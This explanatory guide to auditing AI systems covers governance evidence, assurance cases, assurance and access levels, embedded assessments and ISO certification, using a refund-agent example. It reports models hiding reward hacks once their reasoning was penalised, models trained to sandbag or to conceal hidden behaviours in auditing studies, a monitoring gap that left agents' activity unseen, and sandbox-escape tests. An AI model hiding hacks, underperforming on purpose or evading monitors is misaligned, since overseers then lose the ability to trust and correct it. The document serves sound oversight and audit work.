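For frontier models, the relevant governance record may be about training. Reviewers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly). Training directly on this reasoning can make those signs less reliable.

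Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

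If the 26 per cent roughly reflects the rise in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have seen mentions of hacking fall by more than half and might have concluded that the model had become more honest. From the training record, the reviewer would have learned that the training acted on the reasoning, which is a reason to distrust the reasoning and inspect the solutions. This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the fall.

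A training record can show that a model's chain of thought was exposed to grading without showing how much harm this did. OpenAI found that it had accidentally shown several models' chains of thought to graders, the models that score another model's work, during parts of training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in how well people can monitor those models through their reasoning, but does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees. Its author writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

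The remaining concern is rare behaviour. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those episodes and the grader marked it down each time, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitoring score stayed the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

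Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed the chain-of-thought reasoning in 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that outsiders might see a model behave badly and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that it had not meant to. The post also notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on the chain of thought, which limits the damage to the report's conclusions. A reviewer who finds such an accident should therefore check which claims depend on the affected evidence.

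### Scoring process and outcome separately

Kim and colleagues offer a procedure for combining the two kinds of evidence. It has five steps:

1. The reviewer identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix sets out how far each role should be involved at each stage of the system's life, from the first idea to monitoring after release.
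2. The reviewer interviews these people and concentrates on the stages for which they have most responsibility.
3. The reviewer collects artifacts, which include the data, source code, models and documentation.
4. The reviewer fills in a maturity matrix of 41 subcategories. Each gets one rating for process and another for outcome, on a scale of lagging (1), basic (2), intermediate (3) and industry-leading (4).
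5. The reviewer gives each stage, and then the whole system, one of four grades.

The separate process and outcome ratings show where plans and results differ. For example, a team with a thorough monitoring plan that includes regular user interviews could score 4 for process, but might score 2 for outcome if it has built only part of the monitoring system.

The overall grades have different meanings from the ratings in the matrix. Grade 1 means the reviewer had inadequate access to perform the evaluation. Grade 2 means access was adequate but the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. Grade 3 means the system meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice, and grade 4 means it meets best practice. One lagging subcategory limits its stage to grade 2, and the system as a whole gets the grade of its worst stage. These rules apply to "both process and output", which most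 naturally means that a low rating in either column counts.

An average would hide such failures. The matrix contains 82 ratings, two for each subcategory. A developer with 81 ratings of 4 and a single 1 for having no way to switch off a harmful model would average 3.96, but gets grade 2 under the rules of Kim and colleagues. Averaging lets excellent documentation make up for a missing off switch. Some strengths do compensate for weaknesses, as when a payment cap limits how much money can be lost if someone tricks the model, but then the reviewer should explain how and test the cap.

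Taking the lowest result as the overall grade has its own problems. If a reviewer mistakenly rates 2 per cent of items as 1, at random, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one of the 82 ratings is a mistaken 1, so someone should double-check any rating that decides the grade. Because grade 1 also takes priority over grade 2, a company that expects a bad result could withhold a document and get "inadequate access" as its overall grade instead of a finding of failure. Readers should also look at the report's grades for each stage.

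The refund agent would get grade 1 because the developer of the rented model refused access to its training data. Most products built on someone else's model would get the same grade. Three of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed raised the problem of third-party models, and the suggestions included adding a role for "integrators" and skipping or replacing some stages.

The report template also has the reviewer fill in the process column from interviews and the outcome column from artifacts. A reviewer who followed it literally would rate the retailer's change procedure only on what its staff said. The change log and approval records are artifacts, but they are also evidence of process, so the reviewer should use them for both columns.

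### What the trials found

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They first interviewed four employees of a private firm about its tool for tagging business documents, and used the experience to draft the maturity matrix and fill gaps in the questions. They then interviewed seven people about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Each interview lasted one to two hours.

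The problems began early. The firm had built the tagging tool under pressure to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded poorly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that model, so some knowledge had left with earlier staff.

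Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also heard a short presentation of the framework and commented on it. Most considered it sound and comprehensive, and several thought professionals could learn it easily. Three expected errors from differences in reviewers' skills or judgement, and one warned that these errors could be quite severe. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

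The trials are weak evidence for the combined method because they tested the interviews but not the outcome half of the framework. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents. The firm had already decommissioned the tagging tool, and no members of affected communities took part. The researchers recruited the experts through professional contacts and referrals, and none of the experts had used the framework. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory.

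### Assurance cases

A maturity matrix can show that a system has a weak point without showing which conclusions the weakness undermines. An assurance case makes those connections explicit. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, and it also has room for counter-arguments, which specialists call defeaters. Here is a small one for the refund agent:

- Claim: the live agent never pays more than £200 on one order without staff approval.
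  - Argument: the tested agent kept to the cap, and the live agent is the same as the tested one.
    - Evidence from tests: version 4.1 kept to the cap in every test, including claims split into several parts.
    - Evidence from records: the change log and a comparison of the files.
    - Counter-argument: the live agent is version 4.3 and has a payment tool that the tests did not cover.

The change log was meant to support the claim about the live agent, but it counts against it because it shows that the agent runs version 4.3, which the reviewer has not tested. The claim is unsupported until the reviewer tests that version.

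Barrett and colleagues describe three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a bank record showing £360 refunded on one order without approval. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the fact that an engineer could edit the change log. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The gift-card tool is an example, because the tests of version 4.1 were accurate but do not support a claim about version 4.3.

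In an invented example, a developer claims that it can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this: that the developer monitors for incidents, revises the safety case and follows an emergency protocol. Even if all three are true, the claim also depends on staff carrying out the steps one after another without delay. Writing this premise down lets a reviewer check it. The evidence for the third sub-claim is a successful test of the protocol, but evidence that staff won't follow the protocol under pressure would undermine it. Interviews and incident records may be the best way to find out whether they would.

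Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because the author starts with the desired claim and looks for evidence to support it. They add that a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look rigorous. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, and recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. In Assurance 2.0, the method they use, the team builds the positive case, searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them, then judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

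An author can also make the search for doubts look thorough by listing weak objections and rebutting them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes a written record of each doubt, including its rationale, assumptions and severity. If the author dismisses a doubt, the record should explain why, so that a later reviewer can check the reasoning. For the refund agent, a card might read "Gift cards may not count towards the cap. Severe. Open until version 4.3 passes tests with split claims." According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), automated review tools so far mostly check that an argument is structurally complete and offer little support for judging its content and evidence. These tools could therefore pass a complete diagram that relies on false meeting minutes.

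Some researchers attach a probability to each part of the case and calculate the confidence in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To reach 95 per cent confidence overall, they needed 99.3 per cent in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 95 per cent in each part, the overall figure would be only 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and separate lines of argument for the same claim might improve the result. But a reviewer would probably struggle to justify 99.3 per cent for a statement such as "staff will follow the protocol". Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. These probabilities may still help reviewers decide which doubt to investigate first.

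### Does good process predict good outcomes?

The case for governance evidence rests partly on the premise that good process leads to good systems, which Kim and colleagues do not prove. They would want a randomised study over several years to test whether their own framework improves systems. Reviewers would diagnose problems at some organisations, help fix them, and return later to see whether the systems there had improved more than those at other organisations. They also cite an earlier review that found about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

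The existing evidence is narrower. The tagging tool case suggests that failing to consult users leads to unwanted products, but it is a single case that the researchers reconstructed afterwards. Google's comparison of two training runs is stronger evidence because the runs were similar except for the pressure on the reasoning. It links one training practice to one outcome. OpenAI found no clear effect when its own graders saw the reasoning, so the size of the harm seems to depend on the circumstances. None of this evidence shows that a company with a higher overall maturity score has safer models.

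A reviewer could look for a link in the client's own records, but they usually contain too few cases to establish one. For example, the retailer might have tested 11 of its 14 changes, with wrong payments following one of the tested changes (9 per cent) and two of the three untested ones (67 per cent). If testing made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Staff may also skip tests when they are in a hurry, and hurried changes may be riskier for other reasons.

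The premise is easier to defend for a single control with a clear mechanism. A reviewer can plant a faulty change in a test environment and see whether the standard tests stop it. If they do, the reviewer has direct evidence that the procedure prevents that kind of fault. A general finding that the retailer manages change well doesn't provide similar evidence.

### When the evidence conflicts

If the records describe an effective fraud filter but the reviewer's tests get past it, the reviewer should check that both refer to the same version and date before choosing between them. Many apparent conflicts arise because the system changed between the records and the tests. The test may also be wrong. For example, a tester might have used an account that the retailer had exempted from the filter, or an automated grader might have misclassified a refusal as a payment.

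If the conflict remains after those checks, the wording of the claim determines which evidence matters more. One genuine breach disproves "the agent never pays more than £200 without approval", however good the paperwork is. A test in October cannot show whether staff followed the change procedure in June, and a pass does not excuse them if they ignored it. The reviewer should state separate conclusions on the system and on the controls. A sound system with poor controls may satisfy an insurer for a month, but the next change could break it without anyone noticing. If the controls are good but the system fails a test, the retailer may be able to fix the fault quickly, but the reviewer should also find out why the controls missed it.

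Sometimes neither side has enough evidence to settle the matter. Redwood Research describes three ways to treat information that a company has not supplied. A reader can assume that it would support the company, set aside any statement that comes without evidence, or assume that the company has reported selectively. OpenAI's report looked very reasonable under the first approach, somewhat worse under the second, and "absolutely not convincing" under the third. OpenAI had a commercial reason for some of the gaps, since the amount of computing it uses for training is sensitive.

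The refund reviewer should tell the insurer how the report treats each unresolved point. If the retailer says that gift cards count towards the cap but declines to provide the code or a test copy of version 4.3, the reviewer should disregard the claim and report the question as unresolved. Supplying either would be easy for the retailer, so the insurer has good reason to assume that gift cards don't count when it sets the premium.

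## Levels of assurance and the access each one needs

The insurer also needs to know how thorough the review was. Two reviewers might both report finding no overpayments, one after two interviews and the other after checking six months of payments. Accountants therefore agree on a level of assurance before the work starts. This level determines how much confidence readers can place in the conclusion.

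### Limited and reasonable assurance

The standard ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, about as low as in an audit of financial statements. For limited assurance, the reviewer accepts a higher risk and does less work, mainly asking questions and checking whether figures are consistent with each other. Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 assurance engagements guide* describes this work as still "more than merely nominal".

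Suppose the retailer states that the refund agent kept to its £200 cap from April to September. For limited assurance, the reviewer might interview the engineer, compare the monthly totals of large refunds with those of staff approvals, and investigate any month that looked unusual. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would also match every large refund to a staff approval, test the code that enforces the cap, and compare the payment log with the bank's records.

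For reasonable assurance, the reviewer states that the agent kept to the cap, while for limited assurance, the reviewer states only that they came across nothing to suggest otherwise. A reviewer who had done almost no work could truthfully write the second statement, so readers need to check the description of the work as well as the conclusion.

The IAASB also distinguishes unmodified (clean) conclusions from modified ones. A modified conclusion can be a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. Which one the reviewer gives depends on whether they found an error or lacked evidence, and on whether the problem affects one part of the subject or nearly all of it. The example sentences below all concern the £200 cap, but the facts differ in each row.

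| Conclusion | When the reviewer gives it | Specimen sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, reasonable assurance | The evidence supports the claim | "In our opinion, the refund agent kept to the £200 cap, in all material respects, from 1 April to 30 September 2026." |
| Unmodified, limited assurance | The more limited work revealed no material problem | "From the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the refund agent exceeded the cap." |
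| Qualified | An error or a lack of evidence affects only part of the subject | "Except on 11 orders on 9 May, when an engineer had switched off the approval queue, the refund agent kept to the cap." |
| Adverse | Errors run through the whole subject | "The refund agent did not keep to the cap. It exceeded the cap on 340 orders, in every month of the period." |
| Disclaimer | The reviewer lacks the evidence to judge the subject as a whole | "The retailer has no payment log for April to August, so we express no conclusion on whether the refund agent kept to the cap." |

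A reviewer can modify a conclusion at either level of assurance. The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the system, so a reviewer can have reasonable assurance that an agent is unsafe. The phrase "in all material respects" needs care with AI systems. An accountant might treat a single payment of £201 as immaterial, but under criterion 3 the agent must *never* exceed the cap without approval. The reviewer and the insurer should agree in advance whether they will tolerate any exceptions.

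### Four levels for frontier developers

Accountants' assurance levels set an acceptable risk of error and leave the reviewer to decide what work to do. In their AI Assurance Levels, Brundage and colleagues also specify the time, access and methods, and they grade reviews by how well the reviewer could detect a company's attempts at deception.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
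|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead reviewer | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and its scores for possible next words; the ability to switch safety filters on and off | Some internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; the ability to remove all safeguards | All internals of all models; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | As AAL-3, plus logs across the company's infrastructure that reveal tampering |
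| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, list of key staff, signed statements | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews across several teams | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Full access for several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited attacks, document review, a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attacks, checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automated monitoring, study of model internals, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the verification tools themselves |
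| Readiness in January 2026 | Achievable, with early pilots complete | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |
| Can it detect deliberate deception? | No. The reviewer mostly takes the company's word | Only crude forms, such as cherry-picked test results | Most forms, unless someone has compromised the monitoring or several parties collude | Yes, including fairly small hidden training runs, but perhaps not a completely new trick |

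After three weeks of testing at AAL-1, a reviewer might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack, which is close to the negative wording of limited assurance. At AAL-3, the reviewer could report that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size, but would have to account for the company's computing power to support that claim. If the company's chips could have supplied 100 million hours of computing in a quarter and the disclosed runs used 70 million, the reviewer can't rule out a hidden run until the company explains what happened to the other 30 million.

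Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, including a possible agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, and took the idea of very high assurance from arms control.

In January 2026, AAL-1 was called the peak of current practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two later reviews that went deeper in places. Both involved METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. Neither review reached AAL-2, which requires months of work and a broader look at the company. At OpenAI, the reviewers could not query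 the model involved in the incident.

The Anthropic review doesn't fit any of the scale's four levels, because it gave the reviewer unusually deep access to one system for a short time. An overall level alone doesn't show such differences, so the reviewer's report should also describe the access, duration and breadth separately.

### What each kind of access lets a reviewer find

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three degrees of access to a model, and adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed it.

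| Access | What the reviewer can do | What the reviewer can find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Failures that a tested input triggers, and how often they occur in a sample |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word or some activations (numbers the model computes as it works) | Near-failures that the outputs hide, and sometimes internal signs that the model has recognised a test |
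| White-box | See all weights and activations, calculate gradients and train the model further | Failures that random testing would probably miss, abilities that safety training has hidden, and evidence of what the model represents internally |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, code, documentation and internal test results | Likely causes of failures, and gaps in the developer's own tests |

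Suppose the refund agent answers each claim with one word, "pay" or "refuse", and for a certain false claim it gives "pay" a probability of 0.5 per cent. A reviewer with black-box access would need about 200 runs on average to see one wrong payment, while a reviewer with grey-box access could read the probability after a single run. If the agent reasons at length before it decides, the probability may vary with the reasoning, and the reviewer would need to average it over several runs.

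White-box access lets a reviewer search for failures more efficiently. The reviewer can calculate a gradient to estimate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then use that estimate to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. Training the model further can also reveal abilities the developer tried to remove, because they sometimes return after a small number of new examples.

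Researchers don't use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" consistently. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as black-box even though it includes the model's scores for possible next words, which Casper and colleagues would count as grey-box. A list of what the reviewer could see and change is therefore more informative than the label.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Black-box tests cover only the inputs the reviewer thinks to try. The reviewer also cannot study the parts of a system separately, for example to learn whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. When a language model explains its own decision, its explanation often does not match its actual reasoning.

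Tests for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, show how assurance depends on access. A black-box reviewer could compare the chatbot's answers to users who say they are conservative and users who say they are liberal. If the answers match, the chatbot might still pander on questions the reviewer did not ask. A white-box reviewer could also test whether the user's politics can be worked out from the model's activations. If they can't, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

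*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as a minimum because the results come from the system itself and reflect how it would behave in practice, the same tests work on any kind of model, and the developer discloses less. Casper and colleagues also want reviewers to keep black-box tests, but they disagree with the paper about when a reviewer needs more access.

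*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested what deeper access adds. One team trained some models to hide their abilities in tests, and another team tried to identify those models. Black-box methods failed against models that had learned to imitate a weaker one. Methods that read the models' activations were more promising but also raised false alarms. The most effective method was to train each model briefly on a correct answer to a test question, which brought back the hidden abilities. However, this sometimes improved honest models too, and the second team still could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

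In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58 per cent. White-box tools helped with some models but not others, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

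These results suggest that a reviewer with more access will not always find more. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool or could not distinguish useful evidence from noise in its output. But the investigator was a small language model, and a human specialist might have used the white-box tools better. Some of the black-box tools also needed more than ordinary chat access, such as the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer. None of the white-box tools involved further training, the method that had worked best for Taylor and colleagues. The case for letting reviewers retrain a model is therefore stronger than the case for only letting them read its activations.

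Access is also of little use without enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3. These are easy to confuse with the AALs, but they describe only what a reviewer receives. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

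### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have reasons to limit access. In its August 2025 report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary and protect training data and model weights. Assessors would have to show that they can handle sensitive material before receiving any. The Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and may be impossible if the tests depend on trade secrets.

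The security concern is well founded, because a company cannot undo a leak of its model's weights. Even grey-box access can reveal secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that outsiders can use the probabilities a model returns to work out details of its size and architecture.

Several methods can reduce these risks:

- Reviewers can read sensitive documents at the developer's offices, on the developer's own computers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this can be safer than remote access, for which developers often have to send login credentials over the internet.
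- A small team can see the most sensitive material while the other reviewers see only its conclusions. Companies that are considering a merger already use such "clean teams".
- A reviewer can run white-box analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Casper and colleagues also mention a scheme in which the reviewer develops tests on a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one.
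- The reviewer can give the board the full report and publish a redacted version.

Reviewers also need to keep their test questions private, since a developer who sees them could train its model to answer them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which evaluators ran private questions from a safety benchmark on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the model's weights. The test ran inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts data in memory. Earlier trials of the same software had used only small models that were not in commercial use. This method makes black-box tests harder to game, but it does not give reviewers deeper access to the model.

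Similar hardware can help show which version of a system is running. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs a service that lets outsiders verify the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. Such a check might have alerted the refund reviewer to the change from version 4.1 to 4.3 before testing ended.

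Casper and colleagues add that developers already trust their employees with the same secrets, and that competitors regularly try to recruit those employees. Reviewers could agree not to join a competitor for a fixed period. But a reviewer who works for several developers may still accidentally pass on what they have learned, and a court can order the release of documents. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant.

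The replies on cost are weaker. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some time, but developers would still need staff to supervise the reviewers, and few organisations are qualified to do the reviews.

Even with better security, the parties would still have to decide whether the reviewer must justify a request or the developer must justify a refusal. Under the Forum's approach, the reviewer gets the minimum access needed for the task. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would have the developer grant any relevant request unless it can give a specific reason to refuse. Their rule is better for finding unexpected problems, because a reviewer often cannot explain why a log is important before reading it.

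### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside reviewers work inside the company, usually at its offices, with much the same access as employees who assess similar risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and a reviewer need to settle, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do the reviewers examine? | At least three areas: monitoring of the company's own AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
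| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents together |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they review, if they cannot stay continuously? | On a regular schedule, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | A prior agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
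| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body if the problem is particularly serious or remains unresolved |

All three areas concern risks from the developer's own use of AI. A company might have hundreds of agents writing code and running experiments, while other software monitors them for harmful behaviour. The reviewers would check whether the monitoring covers all important activity, whether it detects bad behaviour and whether anybody acts on the alerts. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one software setting could exclude an agent's activity from the monitoring. An outsider would have had little chance of noticing this flaw.

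Reviewers could examine the limits on agents by instructing a capable model to try to escape from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software. They could also check whether agents have passwords or computing power that their tasks do not need. As far as Charnock, Williams and colleagues knew in September 2026, nobody had tried an assessment of this kind.

To assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, the reviewers would test versions saved at different points during training. A model may openly reason about deceiving its developers halfway through training and later stop mentioning it, so a reviewer who tested only the final version could miss that reasoning.

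The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments. But a reviewer who sits among a company's staff for a year may come to like them, accept their assumptions or hope for a job there. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, temporarily restricting job moves afterwards, and having colleagues based outside the company check the findings. They also want reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on the result.

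Rotating reviewers is difficult because each new reviewer has to learn the company's systems and few people are qualified. Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. However, those inspectors have legal authority. A reviewer whose access depends on a voluntary agreement has more reason to avoid offending the company, so outside checks on the findings are especially important.

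### Missing access and redacted reports

Charnock, Williams and colleagues would have a detailed report explain any limits on the reviewers' access, independence or freedom to publish. Such an explanation is most useful if the reviewer lists:

- the access they requested, what they received and when;
- each refusal, who made it and the reason given;
- any substitute evidence, such as a written answer in place of a log;
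- the conclusions that each gap affects.

A refusal of access during the review should affect the conclusion, which may become qualified or, if the gap is large enough, a disclaimer. A client might try to avoid this by excluding awkward material from the scope beforehand. The refund review excluded the model developer's security because the developer had refused access, so the reviewer could give a clean conclusion on the remaining criteria. Such an exclusion is acceptable only if the report states it near the conclusion, where the insurer will notice it. Under ISAE 3000, accountants should normally turn down a job if the client's restrictions would leave them unable to reach any conclusion.

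Redaction withholds evidence from the reader that the reviewer has seen. The reader can no longer check the reasoning and has to rely more on the reviewer's skill and independence. How much confidence the reader loses depends on what the company was allowed to remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" needs a narrow definition, since almost any unfavourable finding could hurt sales.

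Charnock, Williams and colleagues want reviewers to state whether redactions are material to the conclusions. Practice so far has been looser. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report on its incident except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms, although the reviewers did explain the significance of the redactions. A broader METR report on several developers omitted some supporting context without marking each gap, so readers cannot tell which findings are affected.

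Some agreements might even let the company block the findings and disclose only that a review took place. Suppose reviewers complete 100 reviews, 70 favourable and 30 unfavourable, and companies block 20 of the unfavourable ones. Readers would see 80 reports, 88 per cent of them favourable, compared with 70 per cent of all the reviews. Even if companies also blocked 10 favourable reports to protect trade secrets, two-thirds of the 30 blocked reports would be unfavourable. A bare statement that a review took place would then be a warning sign, although a company could easily present it as reassurance.

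A reader with a particular need can ask for more than the public version. The refund insurer needs to know how many attacks succeeded, how much money they obtained and whether the retailer has fixed the weakness, but it doesn't need the wording of the attacks. If the retailer wants to redact information the insurer needs, the insurer could ask to read the full report at the reviewer's office under a confidentiality agreement.

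## Standards for management systems and attestation reports

The retailer might offer the insurer an existing document, such as a certificate for its AI management or an accountant's report on its controls, instead of paying for a new review. These documents follow published standards and cost the insurer nothing. However, most of them concern the organisation, so the insurer has to work out how much it can learn from them about the refund agent.

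### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation manages the AI systems it provides, develops or uses. The standard is written for organisations of any size and has the same clause structure as the ISO standards for quality and information security, so a company certified to either of those can build on its existing management system (ISO/IEC, 2023).

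The retailer would begin with a scope statement. Under the standard, "organisation" can mean one part of a larger company, so the retailer could certify its online customer service department and leave out the team that forecasts stock. BSI Group, the British standards body, warns companies certified for information security that their existing scope does not automatically cover AI.

The retailer then carries out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment covers risks to the organisation's objectives, such as paying false claims. The impact assessment covers consequences for individuals, groups and society, such as refusing refunds to honest customers who write poor English. A retailer that did only the risk assessment might tune its agent to refuse too many claims.

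Next the retailer chooses its controls and compares them with the 38 in the standard's Annex A. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies what it has included and left out. The Annex A control on verification and validation requires the retailer to define how it tests its AI systems and against which criteria. The standard sets no pass mark, so two certified retailers could run very different tests.

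Once the management system is running, the retailer has to audit it internally, have senior managers review the results and correct any failures. An outside certifier then audits in two stages, first checking the documents and the company's readiness, then what staff do in practice. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. The retailer made 14 changes to the refund agent in six months. At that rate it would make 84 before its certificate expired, and the certifier would probably look at only a few on each visit.

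### Requirements for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI Group's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the certification market. The final draft, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated six months before publication, shows how the rules work.

The draft covers the knowledge needed for three jobs: assessing the application and choosing the audit team, carrying out the audit, and deciding whether to grant the certificate. The knowledge auditors need includes AI methods and tools, legal obligations and the client's line of business. The certifier also has to match the team to the client's "technical area", which for the refund agent might be natural language processing in retail. One person does not need all of this knowledge, because a team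 can pool it. But the certifier defines how deep the knowledge must go, so a requirement that is too low may go uncorrected unless the accreditation body notices it.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses that contain only generic information. It may check whether a client is ready before the certification audit, but it can't use that check to justify a shorter audit. During the audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution.

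A mandatory annex governs audit time. In the draft, the certifier starts from the number of people involved in the life cycle of the organisation's AI systems, then adjusts for other factors. Headcount is a sensible guide to how many interviews and procedures the auditor has to cover, but not to how much damage a system could do. Four people might maintain a refund agent that decides thousands of claims a week, and for a client like that the adjustments matter more than the headcount.

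### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate supports the claim that, within the stated scope, the organisation had a management system that met the standard when the certifier looked. It gives no direct evidence on:

- how often the refund agent pays a false claim or refuses a valid one;
- whether the agent resists an attacker who adapts to its defences;
- which version customers are using, and whether anyone has tested that version against split claims;
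- how the developer of the rented model trained it or protects its weights.

A certified organisation can run a system it knows is weak if it has assessed the risk and the right manager has accepted it. The standard also does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation, as BSI Group acknowledges, and DQS, a German certifier, writes that it does not by itself confer compliance with the EU AI Act.

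The published ISO/IEC 42006 treats certification of a product, process or service as a separate scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. A product certifier may use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating work, but it still has to judge the product. The retailer could therefore truthfully advertise its customer service department as certified, but calling the refund agent itself certified would mislead customers.

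### Attestation under ISAE 3000

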